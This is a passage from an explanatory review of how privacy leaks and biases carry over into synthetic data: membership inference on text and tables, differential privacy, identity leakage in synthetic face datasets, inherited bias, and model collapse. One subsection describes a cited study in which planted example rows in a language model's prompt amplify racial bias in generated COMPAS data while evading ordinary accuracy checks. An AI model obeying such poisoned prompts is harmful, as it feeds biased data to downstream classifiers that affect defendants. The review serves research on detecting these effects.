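When canaries were repeated ten times, the test detected between 12% and 33% of most types at a 1% false positive rate. It detected 12% of the real Enron emails that the researchers had held back for use as canaries, but only 2% of the strings of random tokens. Counting word pairs in the same synthetic emails detected less than 2% of every type. The student could also complete some canaries from their first 50 tokens, so part of their wording had passed through both steps.

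With three repetitions, the catch rate for every type tested fell to between 2% and 3%, not far above guessing. The audit did not include canaries that occurred only once. An email that occurs once is probably hard to detect this way, but people quote emails in their replies, so one message can easily appear in a corpus ten times.

### Rows of numbers

Much of the demand for private synthetic data is for tables, such as patient registers and bank records. *MIA-EPT* (2025) presents an attack on diffusion models that generate tables, and it too uses only their output. Ward's dissertation, *Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Synthetic Data Under Conservative Threat Models* (2026), reports the broadest test, covering 35 datasets and nine kinds of generator. Across 1,525 runs, the best attack had a median AUC of only 0.594 in its 100 most successful runs. Average leakage from tables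 is therefore usually small when attackers know little about the generator, though a few unusual people could still be detected with near certainty.

Language models can also generate tables, and they leak information about their training data differently from other generators because they write numbers digit by digit. *When Tables Leak* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns each row into a string and counts the single-character changes needed to turn a person's row into the nearest synthetic one. A person whose row needs fewer changes is more likely to have been in the training data. This method catches resemblances that numerical distance misses, such as the one between 91,250.37 and 11,250.37, which are 80,000 apart but differ by only one character.

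One set of experiments used prompts that contained 32 to 128 real rows and asked the model for more rows like them. On a baseball dataset, the attack perfectly distinguished the rows in the prompt from other real rows, while attacks based on numerical distance failed. The paper highlights the 20 most successful of 315 runs per model, where the average AUC was 0.97 for two of the three models. Across all runs, the averages were 0.54 to 0.63. Because the model had these rows in its prompt, the results show little about what carries over from training.

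Fine-tuned models leaked less. Most had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.60, and two conventional generators that don't write digit by digit were at about 0.50. RealTabFormer was the most exposed, at 0.59 to 0.70, even though its training checks for synthetic rows that are numerically too close to real ones. Generating ten times as many rows raised its AUC by as much as 0.2. Whether this counts as leakage without copying depends partly on how copying is defined. No whole row needs to match, so the data would pass a filter for duplicate rows, but the attack works largely because runs of digits do match.

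In *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic*, Mustaquim, Kotal and Yi (2025) clustered the output of six table generators and measured the distance from each cluster's most central record to the nearest real record. For a generator based on a language model, the median distance on census data was 0.0000, so at least half of the central records were practically identical to a real person's.

The experiment can't show that anyone's membership leaked, because the researchers trained every generator on the full dataset and held no real records back. Without held-out records, they couldn't calculate a false positive rate or tell whether the synthetic records were any closer to the people in the training set than to similar people outside it. One would also expect chance matches at the center of a dense cluster, since many Americans are married, work 40 hours a week and have a high school diploma.

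### What differential privacy guarantees

Failed attacks can't prove that a dataset is safe, because someone may find a better attack, as the Enron experiment shows. Differential privacy limits all possible attacks at once. Let $M$ be a randomized training procedure, and let $C$ and $C'$ be two corpora that differ only in that one of them contains an extra record. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of outcomes $E$,

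$$\Pr[M(C) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(C') \in E] + \delta$$

Under this definition, adding or removing one record can't make any outcome much more likely. A small $\varepsilon$ means strong protection. The term $\delta$ allows for rare failures. It has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of records, because a procedure that published one randomly chosen person's record would satisfy the definition with a $\delta$ of about that size. Developers usually get the guarantee by adding noise during training.

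The guarantee survives any later processing. Let $f$ be anything that someone does with the trained generator without going back to the private corpus, such as sampling from it, training a student on the samples or attacking the student. Then $f(M(C))$ lands in $E$ exactly when $M(C)$ lands in the set of generators that $f$ sends to $E$, written $f^{-1}(E)$:

$$\Pr[f(M(C)) \in E] = \Pr[M(C) \in f^{-1}(E)] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(C') \in f^{-1}(E)] + \delta$$

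The last probability equals $\Pr[f(M(C')) \in E]$, so the output of $f$ satisfies the same inequality with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. If $f$ is itself random, one can apply the argument to each fixed set of its random choices and average the results. The same guarantee therefore covers the synthetic data and the student, and generating ten times as many records does not weaken it. However, a developer can easily break the condition by accident. Removing near-copies by comparing the synthetic data with the private corpus uses the corpus again, so the guarantee no longer automatically covers the filtered dataset.

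The bound on membership inference follows directly. Let $E$ be the set of outcomes for which the attacker answers "member". The definition then becomes

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta = 0$ and a 1% FPR, no attacker can identify more than 2.7% of the members. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2,981, so the bound on the TPR is 2,981% and doesn't constrain the attacker. The bound falls below 100% only when the FPR is below about 0.03%.

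A weak formal guarantee may still give useful protection. Mitchell and colleagues trained a small generator with so little noise that its formal guarantee was almost meaningless, then attacked its weights using canaries that occurred once. The noise brought most types of canary below the researchers' threshold for concern, a TPR of 75% at a 25% FPR, which is the highest TPR that $\varepsilon = \ln 3$ (about 1.1) allows at that FPR. A few types stayed above the threshold, so the noise reduced memorization but did not make the model safe.

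Strong privacy protection can make synthetic data much less useful. Ward and colleagues found that their attack on digits did barely better than guessing at best against a language model fine-tuned with $\varepsilon = 10$. But classifiers trained on that model's synthetic tables also did no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.50, compared with 0.92 for those trained on RealTabFormer's tables. It is hard to give the privacy method much credit for protecting tables that retained so little useful information.

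### Reports of leakage despite the guarantee

The abstract of Mustaquim and colleagues' paper reports measurable membership leakage "even when the generator is trained with differential privacy". Leakage beyond the bound would mean that either the theorem or the software was wrong, but the theorem allows synthetic records to be close to real ones. A privately trained generator is supposed to learn where real records are concentrated, and a synthetic record in such a region will be close to those of many real people, including people who weren't in the training data. Showing a violation would require a TPR above the limit, which the study's design can't produce.

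The paper's figures for the private generators also conflict. According to its summary, fewer than 10% of their central records were within a distance of 0.1 of a real record on the census and bank data. But its table shows that for PrivBayes, a differentially private generator, at least 90% of the central records on the census data were within about 0.05 of one. Elsewhere, the paper describes differential privacy as a way to reduce the risk it found. None of this gives much reason to doubt the theorem.

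Stadler and colleagues did find a real violation of the privacy guarantee. They tested PrivBayes and another private generator with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, for which TPR minus FPR can't exceed $e^{0.1} - 1$, or about 0.105. For two of the five unusual hospital patients, the difference was above 0.9. This happened because the software read the range of each numerical column and the list of categories directly from the private data, a step the guarantee didn't cover. If only one patient had a rare category, that category could appear in the synthetic data only if her record was in the corpus. After the researchers changed the software to get this information from elsewhere, the difference was within the bound for most of the unusual patients. They couldn't fully explain why it still exceeded the bound for the others.

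The privacy proof applies to the procedure as written, but the program a data holder runs may not implement it correctly. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls the idea that synthetic data is inherently private a "dangerous misconception" and recommends membership tests before release, even when the generator has a formal guarantee. A successful attack in these tests can reveal a bug, though a failed attack can't confirm the claimed $\varepsilon$.

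### What the guarantee leaves out

Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning records. Its guarantee does not limit what passes from the base model's training corpus into the synthetic data. Ward and colleagues point out that some models were probably pretrained on popular benchmark tables. If a base model memorized a person's row during pretraining, adding noise while fine-tuning on that row does not protect it.

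Differential privacy also doesn't hide what many records have in common, and if it did, the synthetic data would be useless. If most workers at a factory have damaged lungs, private synthetic data can show this, and anyone who knows that a man works there can infer that he probably has damaged lungs too. Leaving his record out of the dataset wouldn't prevent this, since his coworkers' records show the same pattern. Similarly, a guarantee about single letters gives little protection to a doctor's private phone number that appears in 500 patients' letters, and it doesn't hide a bias that runs through the whole corpus.

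The definition covers one record, but a person may have many. With $\delta = 0$, a guarantee of $\varepsilon$ per record becomes $k\varepsilon$ for someone with $k$ records, because each one can multiply the odds by $e^{\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon = 1$ and a 1% FPR, the bound rises from 2.7% for one record to 55% for four, and for five it exceeds 100%. Ward found a similar problem in testing, where attacks on one table at a time underestimate a person's exposure if their data is spread over several linked tables. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore advise developers to decide what the guarantee should protect, such as a record or everything from one user, and to limit how much each user contributes. If the guarantee covers each photograph separately, it gives almost no assurance to an actor with 50 photographs in the collection.

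## Real identities in synthetic face datasets

If a training collection includes 50 photographs of an actor, a membership test may reveal that they were used. The generator may also produce new pictures of his face, which a search for copied photographs would miss. Researchers have studied this mostly in face recognition, where developers increasingly train models on pictures of people who supposedly don't exist.

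### Why face recognition turned to synthetic people

A face recognition model learns to tell people apart by training on many pictures of each of thousands of people. Companies and universities used to collect these pictures from the web without asking the people in them. Conway, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Training face verification models from generated face identity data*, point out that a dataset with this many "celebrities" needs a loose definition of celebrity, and that many of the people included object. Ethical and legal complaints have since led the owners of many datasets to withdraw them. Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Faces*, list 16 training datasets of real faces, 13 of which were once public. Of those 13, 10 were no longer available from their creators.

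Synthetic faces seem to avoid the privacy problems of real ones because the people they show are invented. Science News' *Can fake faces make AI training more ethical?* describes them as belonging to no actual people. *Improving biometric privacy with generative AI*, a news item from the Swiss research institute Idiap, claims that one synthetic dataset "eliminates the risk of exposing real individuals' identities".

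The generators still learn from real faces. Most are diffusion models or generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to make pictures that a second network can't tell from real ones. Three collections supply most of the photographs. CASIA-WebFace has 494,414 pictures of about 10,500 people from the film database IMDb, and WebFace4M has about 4 million pictures of celebrities from Google's image search. Nobody asked the people in either collection for permission. FFHQ has 70,000 pictures from the photo site Flickr under permissive licenses, but the photographer grants the license and may not be the person in the picture. Microsoft instead rendered DigiFace-1M from scans of 511 people who had consented, but its faces look unnatural.

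A face recognition dataset needs many pictures of each invented person, so the generator has to keep the face constant while the pose and lighting change. Developers usually give the generator an identity signal, often an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a recognition model computes to summarize a face. Real people's identities can enter the dataset through this signal as well as through the generator's training photographs.

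In *Identity-driven Three-Player Generative Adversarial Network for Synthetic-based Face Recognition*, Kolf, Rieber and colleagues (2023) describe IDNet, a dataset of 10,572 synthetic people. They gave its generator one label for each of the 10,572 real people in CASIA-WebFace. During training, the second network receives each real photograph with its label, so the generator does best if its pictures for label 500 resemble person 500. Kolf and colleagues nevertheless reported very low similarity between the real and synthetic people.

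### What counts as an identity leak

Recognition models compare two faces by the cosine similarity of their embeddings $e_a$ and $e_b$:

$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{e_a \cdot e_b}{\lVert e_a \rVert\,\lVert e_b \rVert}$$

Face recognition systems report a match if the similarity between two face images is above a threshold. The false match rate is the share of image pairs showing different people that score above that threshold.

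An identity leak occurs when a synthetic face resembles someone in the original corpus more closely than it would have if the corpus had contained no pictures of them. A copied photograph usually leaks an identity, but a leak can occur without one. A chance lookalike is not a leak, because it would resemble the person just as closely if the generator had not been trained on their pictures. Labeling errors in real datasets can make very high similarity between strangers seem normal. For example, an actress filed under two names is counted as two strangers with the same face.

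An early experiment tested for leaked identities separately from copied photographs. Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2021), in *This Person (Probably) Exists. Identity Membership Attacks Against GAN Generated Faces*, trained GANs on photographs of known people. They then trained a classifier on other photographs of 8,631 people, only some of whom were in the GAN's training set, and flagged the people whose faces it found most often in the GAN's output. When a GAN was trained on 111 people, 69.5% of those flagged had been in its training set, compared with 1.3% for random picks. With 880 people, the figure was 14.3%, compared with 10.2% for random picks. Training on more people didn't protect those with many more photographs than the rest. In one test, the training set had 300 photographs each of 80 people and 20 each of another 2,000. Of the people flagged, 56% belonged to the group of 80,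 who made up 0.9% of the candidates.

### Six datasets and their training photographs

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024), in *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, looked for leaked training images in published synthetic datasets. They compared SFace, IDNet and DCFace with CASIA-WebFace, and two versions of IDiff-Face with FFHQ. GANDiffFace was made with two generators, but they compared it only with FFHQ, the first generator's training data. For each dataset, they used a single face recognition model to compare every synthetic image with every real one, then inspected the 1,500 most similar pairs by eye.

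They found convincing leaks in all six datasets. Some synthetic pictures were slightly altered training photographs, while others showed the same face in a different pose or light. Several observers agreed unanimously on the published pairs. The makers of DCFace had already removed pictures that were too similar to the training images, yet leaks were easy to find among its top 100 pairs.

The study shows that leaks occur but doesn't estimate how many people they affect. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel discarded many of the most similar pairs. Some showed children, who are hard for both recognition models and human observers to tell apart, some contained no face, and in others the two people didn't look the same. They acknowledge that such judgments can be biased. They also had no control group of real people whom the generators hadn't seen.

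In their most alarming result, almost every synthetic picture matched some training photograph at a threshold where the model wrongly matched only 0.01% of pairs of different people in a standard test. They warn against treating these matches as leaks. At that error rate, comparing one picture with 10,000 photographs of other people would produce about one false match on average.

### How many matches chance produces

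Suppose a developer compares 10,000 synthetic people with 10,000 real ones, using one picture of each and a false match rate of one in a million. The expected number of false matches is

$$10{,}000 \times 10{,}000 \times 10^{-6} = 100$$

The comparison makes 100 million pairs, so a false match rate of one in a million yields about 100 matches even if the generator never saw any of the real people. To expect fewer than one false match, the developer needs a rate below one in 100 million. Confirming such a rate would take about 300 million pairs of different people without a single match. With 50 pictures of each person, there are 250 billion pairs, and the one-in-a-million rate gives 250,000 false matches.

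At the 0.01% rate in the 2024 study, a synthetic picture should match about 49 photographs in CASIA-WebFace and 7 in FFHQ by chance. Most synthetic pictures would therefore have at least one match, so chance can explain the alarming figure without any leak.

The false match rate also depends on whose faces are compared. Colbois, de Freitas Pereira and Marcel (2021), in *On the use of automatically generated synthetic image datasets*, compared about 11,000 synthetic faces with FFHQ and found more lookalikes than in a reference population of real people. The closest pairs were mostly children. Rejecting new synthetic faces that were too similar to earlier ones removed most of the children and the excess of lookalikes. The closest remaining pairs appeared to be East Asian faces, which the researchers suspect their recognition model also distinguished poorly.

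### Comparing synthetic faces with real strangers

*Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) shows that the threshold method can find matches that aren't evidence of leakage. Across nine synthetic datasets, at a false match rate of 0.1%, practically every synthetic picture matched someone in CASIA-WebFace, even when the generator had never used that collection. The researchers call matches of this second kind phantom leakage. Some people appear in more than one real collection, but that can't explain matches for whole datasets.

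The results also varied greatly between recognition models. One model matched 0.3% of the pictures in the dataset HyperFace to someone in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, while another matched 97.4%. The researchers set each model's threshold for a match on a standard test with only 3,000 pairs of different people, so a false match rate of 0.1% means about three wrong matches. The same threshold may give a very different false match rate on another collection.

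Their alternative, Scaled Overlap, uses no threshold. For each synthetic face, they find the most similar real face. For each real face, they find the most similar face of a different real person. They average the similarities from five recognition models, then calculate how often a randomly chosen synthetic face is closer to its nearest match than a randomly chosen real face is to its own:

$$\text{SO} = 100 \times \Pr[\,s_{\text{synthetic}} > s_{\text{real}}\,]$$

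A score of 50 means that synthetic people resemble real people about as much as real strangers resemble each other. The researchers calculated it for single pictures and for people, using the average embedding of each person's pictures. These are some of the highest scores for people:

| Synthetic dataset | Real collection | How the generator used the collection | Score for pictures | Score for people |
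|---|---|---|---|---|
| CemiFace | WebFace4M | Identity signal | 53.7 | 93.3 |
| SFace2 | CASIA-WebFace | Training and labels | 29.7 | 68.5 |
| IDNet | CASIA-WebFace | Training and labels | 26.1 | 57.1 |
| IDiff-Face | WebFace4M | Not at all | 26.8 | 47.6 |
| DCFace | CASIA-WebFace | Training and identity signal | 20.4 | 43.4 |
| IDiff-Face | FFHQ | Training | 21.3 | 38.8 |

Only the first three datasets scored above 50. CemiFace contained real photographs. Files 51 to 55 in its folders were copies of a real picture, apparently because its makers had imitated DCFace, which repeats one synthetic picture five times. The 2025 survey noticed the repeated files but described them as deliberate label noise. Without these files, CemiFace's score fell to 49 for pictures but only to 89 for people (the paper prints 0.49 and 0.89, evidently on a scale from 0 to 1). Most of the leak was therefore in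 the generated faces. CemiFace scored only 44.4 on CASIA-WebFace, its generator's training set, so the identity signal seems to have leaked more than the training photographs did.

Of the datasets from the 2024 study, IDNet still shows a leak, though its score of 57.1 isn't far above the 47.6 that IDiff-Face got against a collection it never used. SFace2, the successor to SFace, shows a clearer leak. DCFace and IDiff-Face show no overall excess. The new study didn't test SFace itself or GANDiffFace.

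A score below 50 doesn't refute the individual pairs found in 2024, because Scaled Overlap is an average. If 100 of DCFace's 10,000 people were perfect doubles, scoring 100, and the rest averaged 42.8, the dataset would still score 43.4. Borsukiewicz and colleagues agree that direct comparison and visual inspection are better for finding individual cases. Errors in the data can also lower the score, so a low score is weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of a leak. Mislabeled people lower it by making real strangers look more alike, and flaws in synthetic pictures can lower it by making them look less like any real face.

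### The claim of no privacy compromise

The 2025 survey has the same lead author but is more optimistic. According to its full title, synthetic datasets can achieve reliable recognition "without privacy compromise". The evidence on performance is fairly good. Models trained on the best synthetic dataset, VariFace, averaged 95.67% across five tests, compared with 94.70% for models trained on CASIA-WebFace. But VariFace had 6 million pictures, about 12 times as many, and at roughly equal size the average was 94.11%. Its makers had not released it, so outsiders couldn't check it for leaks.

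The evidence on privacy is much weaker. Borsukiewicz and colleagues used one recognition model and compared the available datasets only with CASIA-WebFace, even though some generators were trained on other datasets. They found low similarity for most of the closest matches, but reported potential leaks in the IDNet, IDiff-Face and Vec2Face datasets. They also found many highly similar faces in GANDiffFace and suggested that CASIA-WebFace overlaps with FFHQ. The similar faces may also come from GANDiffFace's second generator, which was built on a model trained on billions of web images. Even a leaky synthetic dataset probably exposes fewer people than half a million real photographs would, but that is a weaker claim than the one in the title.

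Some developers rely on filters. *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (2025) describes a filter that compares generated people with the real ones in WebFace4M, and says it ensures no identity leaks. The same approach failed for DCFace, and it also depends on a similarity threshold.

### A control group the generator never saw

The best way to settle whether a generator leaks real identities is to divide the real people at random into two equal groups before training. The developer trains the generator on one group, keeps the other away from both the generator and the model that supplies its identity signal, and then compares the synthetic people with both groups. Chance lookalikes should be equally common in each group, and children or mislabeled people should affect both equally on average. Any extra resemblance to the training group is a leak. This test is impossible for a finished dataset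 whose generator used the whole collection, so Scaled Overlap instead compares real people within the training collection.

In *FaceKit*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a GAN on 3,602 photographs of 2,547 patients with 50 rare diseases and held out 957 photographs of another 661 patients. For each of three recognition models, they set the threshold so that 1% of the held-out photographs matched a training patient with the same disease. Only 0.13% to 0.17% of the synthetic faces matched at that threshold. When they loosened it so that 20% of the held-out photographs matched, 13% to 16% of the synthetic faces did.

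These rates may be low partly because recognition models can easily tell the synthetic faces from real ones. In a second test, the synthetic faces were slightly closer to the training group than to the control group, by 1.2 to 2.0 percentage points on a measure of how often a face's nearest neighbor comes from the other set. The difference was statistically clear for only one of the three models. Chen and colleagues interpret it as a slight overall shift toward the training data, without copies of individual patients. That seems reasonable, but the four smallest disease groups had too few patients to rule out a leak. They also had to test a separate generator because they had trained their released generator on all the photographs, leaving no control group.

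### Whether a recognition model learns the real person

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether a model trained on leaked faces recognizes the real people better than it recognizes others. One could train a recognition model from scratch on the synthetic faces, then measure how often it correctly matches two new photographs of the same real person. If it did better for people in the generator's training set than for the control group, their identities would have passed through the generator into the recognition model.

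Conway and colleagues came close to testing this in 2021. They checked whether a recognition model had higher confidence on pictures of people from MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of celebrity photographs, than on pictures of an equal number of people from elsewhere. People from MS-Celeb-1M made up 78% of the highest-confidence pictures for a model trained on that collection, but 51%, about chance, for a model trained on synthetic faces. However, the generator of those faces was trained on FFHQ photographs, and the people in MS-Celeb-1M could influence it only through a recognition model that guided its training. The study didn't test the people in FFHQ, whose faces were more likely to leak.

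*Have I Seen You?* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify the dataset a face recognition model was trained on. Training pushes the embeddings of different people apart, so the embeddings should be farther apart for people in the training data than for people outside it. The researchers trained 11 recognition models, each on a different synthetic dataset, and this test identified the right dataset every time. They then used it to choose among seven real collections, and it picked one used to train the generator in 6 of 11 cases. That is weak evidence of a trace, because FFHQ was used to train seven of the generators, so always answering "FFHQ" would have been right more often. The test also can't show whether a model recognizes any particular person.

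CemiFace is the obvious dataset for a direct test, since its student models train on real photographs as well as on faces that resemble real people. The effect is probably smaller in most of the other datasets, where the ten real photographs closest to a synthetic picture typically show six to eight different people. A model trained on such blends should be less likely to learn any one person's face.

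## Inherited bias and the loss of rare cases

A filter for copies can't detect a bias, because a bias is a property of the whole dataset. To see whether one carries over, researchers have to compare proportions in the synthetic data with those in the generator's training set.

Bias here means a measurable gap between groups, or between a dataset and a reference distribution. Suppose 90% of the nurses in a photo collection are women. A generator trained on it preserves the gap if 90% of the nurses it draws are women, and amplifies it if 98% are. It introduces a new bias if it draws nearly all of them as young when the photos showed all ages. Carry-over includes the amplified gap, which would not exist without the original one, but not the new bias.

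Sampling alone can widen a gap between two probabilities. Developers often sample text at a temperature below 1, which makes likely words likelier. Suppose a model gives "she" a probability of 60% and "he" 40%. A temperature of 0.5 squares both numbers and rescales them, so "she" appears $0.36/(0.36+0.16) \approx 69\%$ of the time. If a student learns that proportion exactly and a developer samples from it in the same way, the figure rises to 84%.

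### Training a model on its own biased text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, tested what a student model picks up from biased text. They had the language model Llama 3.1 8B write short biographies and answer opinion questions, then fine-tuned the same model on mixtures of real data and 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% synthetic data. Some prompts just asked for a biography of a dentist, for example. Others specified a gender or culture, hinted at one through a name, or described two colleagues and asked for a biography of the outstanding one.

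The fine-tuned models then guessed people's professions from real biographies. Adding synthetic text raised their accuracy for men and lowered it for women, whatever the share of synthetic text or the type of prompt. The salaries they recommended rose for both sexes, but usually more for men. In the tests on culture, the effect depended on the task. The models got worse at detecting misogyny, homophobia and insults even when the synthetic share was small, and kept getting worse as it grew. But at shares of 10% and 20%, they generally got better at detecting spam, hate speech and offensive language.

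When the researchers repeated the process for several rounds with 50% synthetic text, the salary gap kept widening. Accuracy eventually fell for men as well as women.

The direction of the bias depended on the model. In a larger test with GPT-4o-mini, recommended salaries fell for men and rose for women, perhaps because OpenAI had tuned the model for fairness. Four Qwen models shifted in favor of men, and the salary gap was generally wider in the larger ones. A DeepSeek model shifted in favor of women. Counting the men and women in the synthetic data would not have predicted these results. Given neutral prompts, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for every profession except architect.

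These experiments are better evidence about the second step than the first. Li and colleagues trace the biases to web text, but they did not retrain Llama on a different corpus to check. The student was also the generator, so it already had whatever biases the synthetic text expressed. Their "bias ratio" is the share of synthetic text, and they did not run a comparison on balanced synthetic text, so some of the harm could come from training on model output of any kind.

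They tried three remedies. One put a warning before each synthetic text that it might contain bias, which worked best for simple tasks such as guessing professions. Another replaced names, pronouns and cultural labels with placeholders. This helped most when the synthetic share was 5%, and it was usually the weakest of the three on the gender tasks. The third added a penalty to the training loss:

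$$\left\lVert \bar{\phi}_{\text{real}} - \bar{\phi}_{\text{synthetic}} \right\rVert^2$$

Here $\bar{\phi}$ is the average of the model's internal representations of a set of texts, so the penalty pushes the two averages together. The penalty did best on salary and hiring recommendations, though with 50% synthetic text some results were still slightly worse than with no synthetic text. No remedy worked across all tasks and types of bias. Matching averages is also a weak constraint, because two sets of texts can have the same average and still treat a small group very differently.

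### Bias that comes from the prompt

A generator can also pick up a bias from examples in its prompt. Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, gave four language models between 20 and 100 example rows of a table and asked for more rows. The share of Black people in the output rose roughly linearly with their share in the examples, and the effect was stronger with more examples. The models also copied relationships between columns. When the researchers varied the share of women in the examples who had high incomes, the share among synthetic women changed with it, while the share among synthetic men stayed near 50%.

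They then imagined an attacker who controls some of the examples. The attacker plants records of African-American defendants who reoffended in a prompt with 80 rows from COMPAS, a dataset used to predict reoffending. The researchers trained a classifier on the synthetic rows and tested it on real defendants. The table shows the gap in outcomes between African-American defendants and everyone else, in percentage points:

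| Generator | Gap in synthetic data: no planted rows | 30% planted | 60% planted | Gap in classifier's predictions: no planted rows | 30% planted | 60% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-8B | 13 | 25 | 33 | 12 | 32 | 29 |
| Mistral-7B | 19 | 38 | 43 | 5 | 27 | 35 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 14 | 25 | 41 | 23 | 27 | 43 |
| Qwen-70B | 51 | 72 | 85 | 34 | 43 | 57 |

A classifier trained on real data had a gap of 13 points. The planted rows barely changed the classifiers' overall accuracy, so an ordinary quality check would have missed the attack. The exact figures may be unreliable, because a separate comparison in the same paper gives much larger gaps for Granite, apparently with the same setup. On a diabetes dataset, the planted rows reduced an existing gap, so the attack would have looked like an improvement on a test for equal outcomes.

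This bias comes from the prompt, so it is not carry-over from the original corpus. The 51-point gap from Qwen with no planted rows is harder to explain. Random sets of 80 real rows rarely had a gap above 35 points, so Qwen probably added bias of its own, which could come from its training data.

Removing example rows until the groups had nearly equal outcomes reduced the classifier's gap from 32 to 12 points for Granite, but only from 43 to 36 for Qwen. Telling Qwen to balance the outcomes reduced its gap to 5 points but made the classifier much less accurate.

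### Two calculations of collapse

Repeated training on generated data can also erase parts of a distribution. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Models first lose information about the tails of the distribution, its rare cases. Later, their output has little resemblance to the original data and often little variety. The main cause is that every dataset is finite. Further errors arise because models can't represent the data exactly and training procedures are imperfect.

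A bell curve shows how variety shrinks. Draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw 100 numbers from that, and so on. The simplest fit sets the variance to the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Since the sample is closer to its own mean than to the true one, this estimate is on average too small by a factor of $1 - 1/100$. After $t$ generations,

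$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = 0.99^t\,\sigma_0^2$$

The expected variance falls by 1% per generation, and by half after about 69.

Statisticians often correct the estimate by dividing by 99 instead of 100, and Shumailov and colleagues use this version in their theorem. The expected variance then stays constant, but they prove that the variance in any one chain of models still goes to zero with probability 1. The typical chain loses about 1% of its variance per generation, while a few chains develop very large variances that keep the average up. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for defining collapse by the likely result of a single run, since a developer who trains a large language model can't average over many runs.

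Rare categories can disappear much faster. If a category has a frequency of 0.001, the chance that it is missing from 1,000 samples is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

If the next generator reproduces the frequencies in its data, a category missing from that data gets a probability of zero and never returns. The chance that the category has vanished is about 53% after two generations and 84% after ten. Its average frequency over many chains is still 0.001, so in the chains where it survives to the tenth generation, it is on average about six times as common as at the start. In the long run, a category with starting frequency $q$ either vanishes, with probability $1-q$, or becomes the only one left, with probability $q$.

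The chance of losing a category depends on how many times it is expected to appear in the sample. A category expected to appear ten times has about a 0.005% chance of being missed in one generation. Generated data can therefore carry common patterns through many generations but lose a group with only a few members in the first. Shumailov and colleagues note that rare events often matter to marginalized groups.

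The loss of rare cases need not be permanent, because real generators do more than count categories. A pretrained base model may retain information about something that is missing from its latest training data.

The researchers tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, using Wikipedia articles. Each generation of the model wrote continuations of passages from the articles, and the next was fine-tuned on them. The first model, fine-tuned on real text, had a perplexity of 34 on real test articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. In later generations trained without real text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

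Later models wrote more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some that it would almost never have written. Given a passage about church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. Collapse can therefore introduce errors as well as lose rare cases. The experiment may overstate the loss of rare text because the models used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing them at random.

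### Adding to real data instead of replacing it

Critics of the more alarming predictions object that developers keep their real data after training a model. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that collapse did not occur when synthetic data accumulated alongside the real data.

The mean of the bell curve shows why this helps. For simplicity, keep the variance fixed at $\sigma^2$ and add $n$ new samples per generation. If each generation replaces the last, the mean picks up a fresh random error with variance $\sigma^2/n$ every time, so its total error after $t$ generations has variance $t\sigma^2/n$, which grows without limit. If the data accumulates, the $k$th batch makes up only $1/k$ of the pool and moves the mean by only $1/k$ of its own error. The total is then

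$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{t^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

However many generations follow, the variance of the error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first fit.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the accumulation result, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of collapse in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025). Some definitions require the average error to grow without limit, while others count any increase over training on real data alone. Two teams looked at the same figure, in which a measure of image error doubled and then leveled off, and only one called it collapse. Such differences may explain part of the disagreement about accumulation. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data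 can cause collapse, and *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites work showing that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that total collapse would take far too long to matter. In the simple model that only counts categories, the expected time until one category is left grows in proportion to the dataset's size. With web-scale data, they estimate, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. But rare categories can disappear much sooner. A category expected to appear once in a dataset has a 37% chance of being lost in the first generation, whether the dataset has a thousand items or a trillion. Schaeffer and colleagues agree that some rare data will be lost, though they can't say how much or how quickly.

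Adding fresh real data doesn't always keep a rare group from shrinking. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained chains of small diffusion models on 128 points at a time, 40 of them new and real. They added random noise to the synthetic points before each round. The rare group made up 5% of the real distribution, and after six rounds its most typical members had fallen below half their proper share in 26% of the chains. When they added noise to only a quarter of the synthetic points, but with twice the spread, this happened in 52%.

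An audit that only counts a group's members can miss the loss. In a test with small pictures of clothing and accessories, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags after six rounds. That count would have looked normal, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their proper share. The noise had pushed pictures of other things across the classifier's boundary into the bag category and moved typical bags away from its center.

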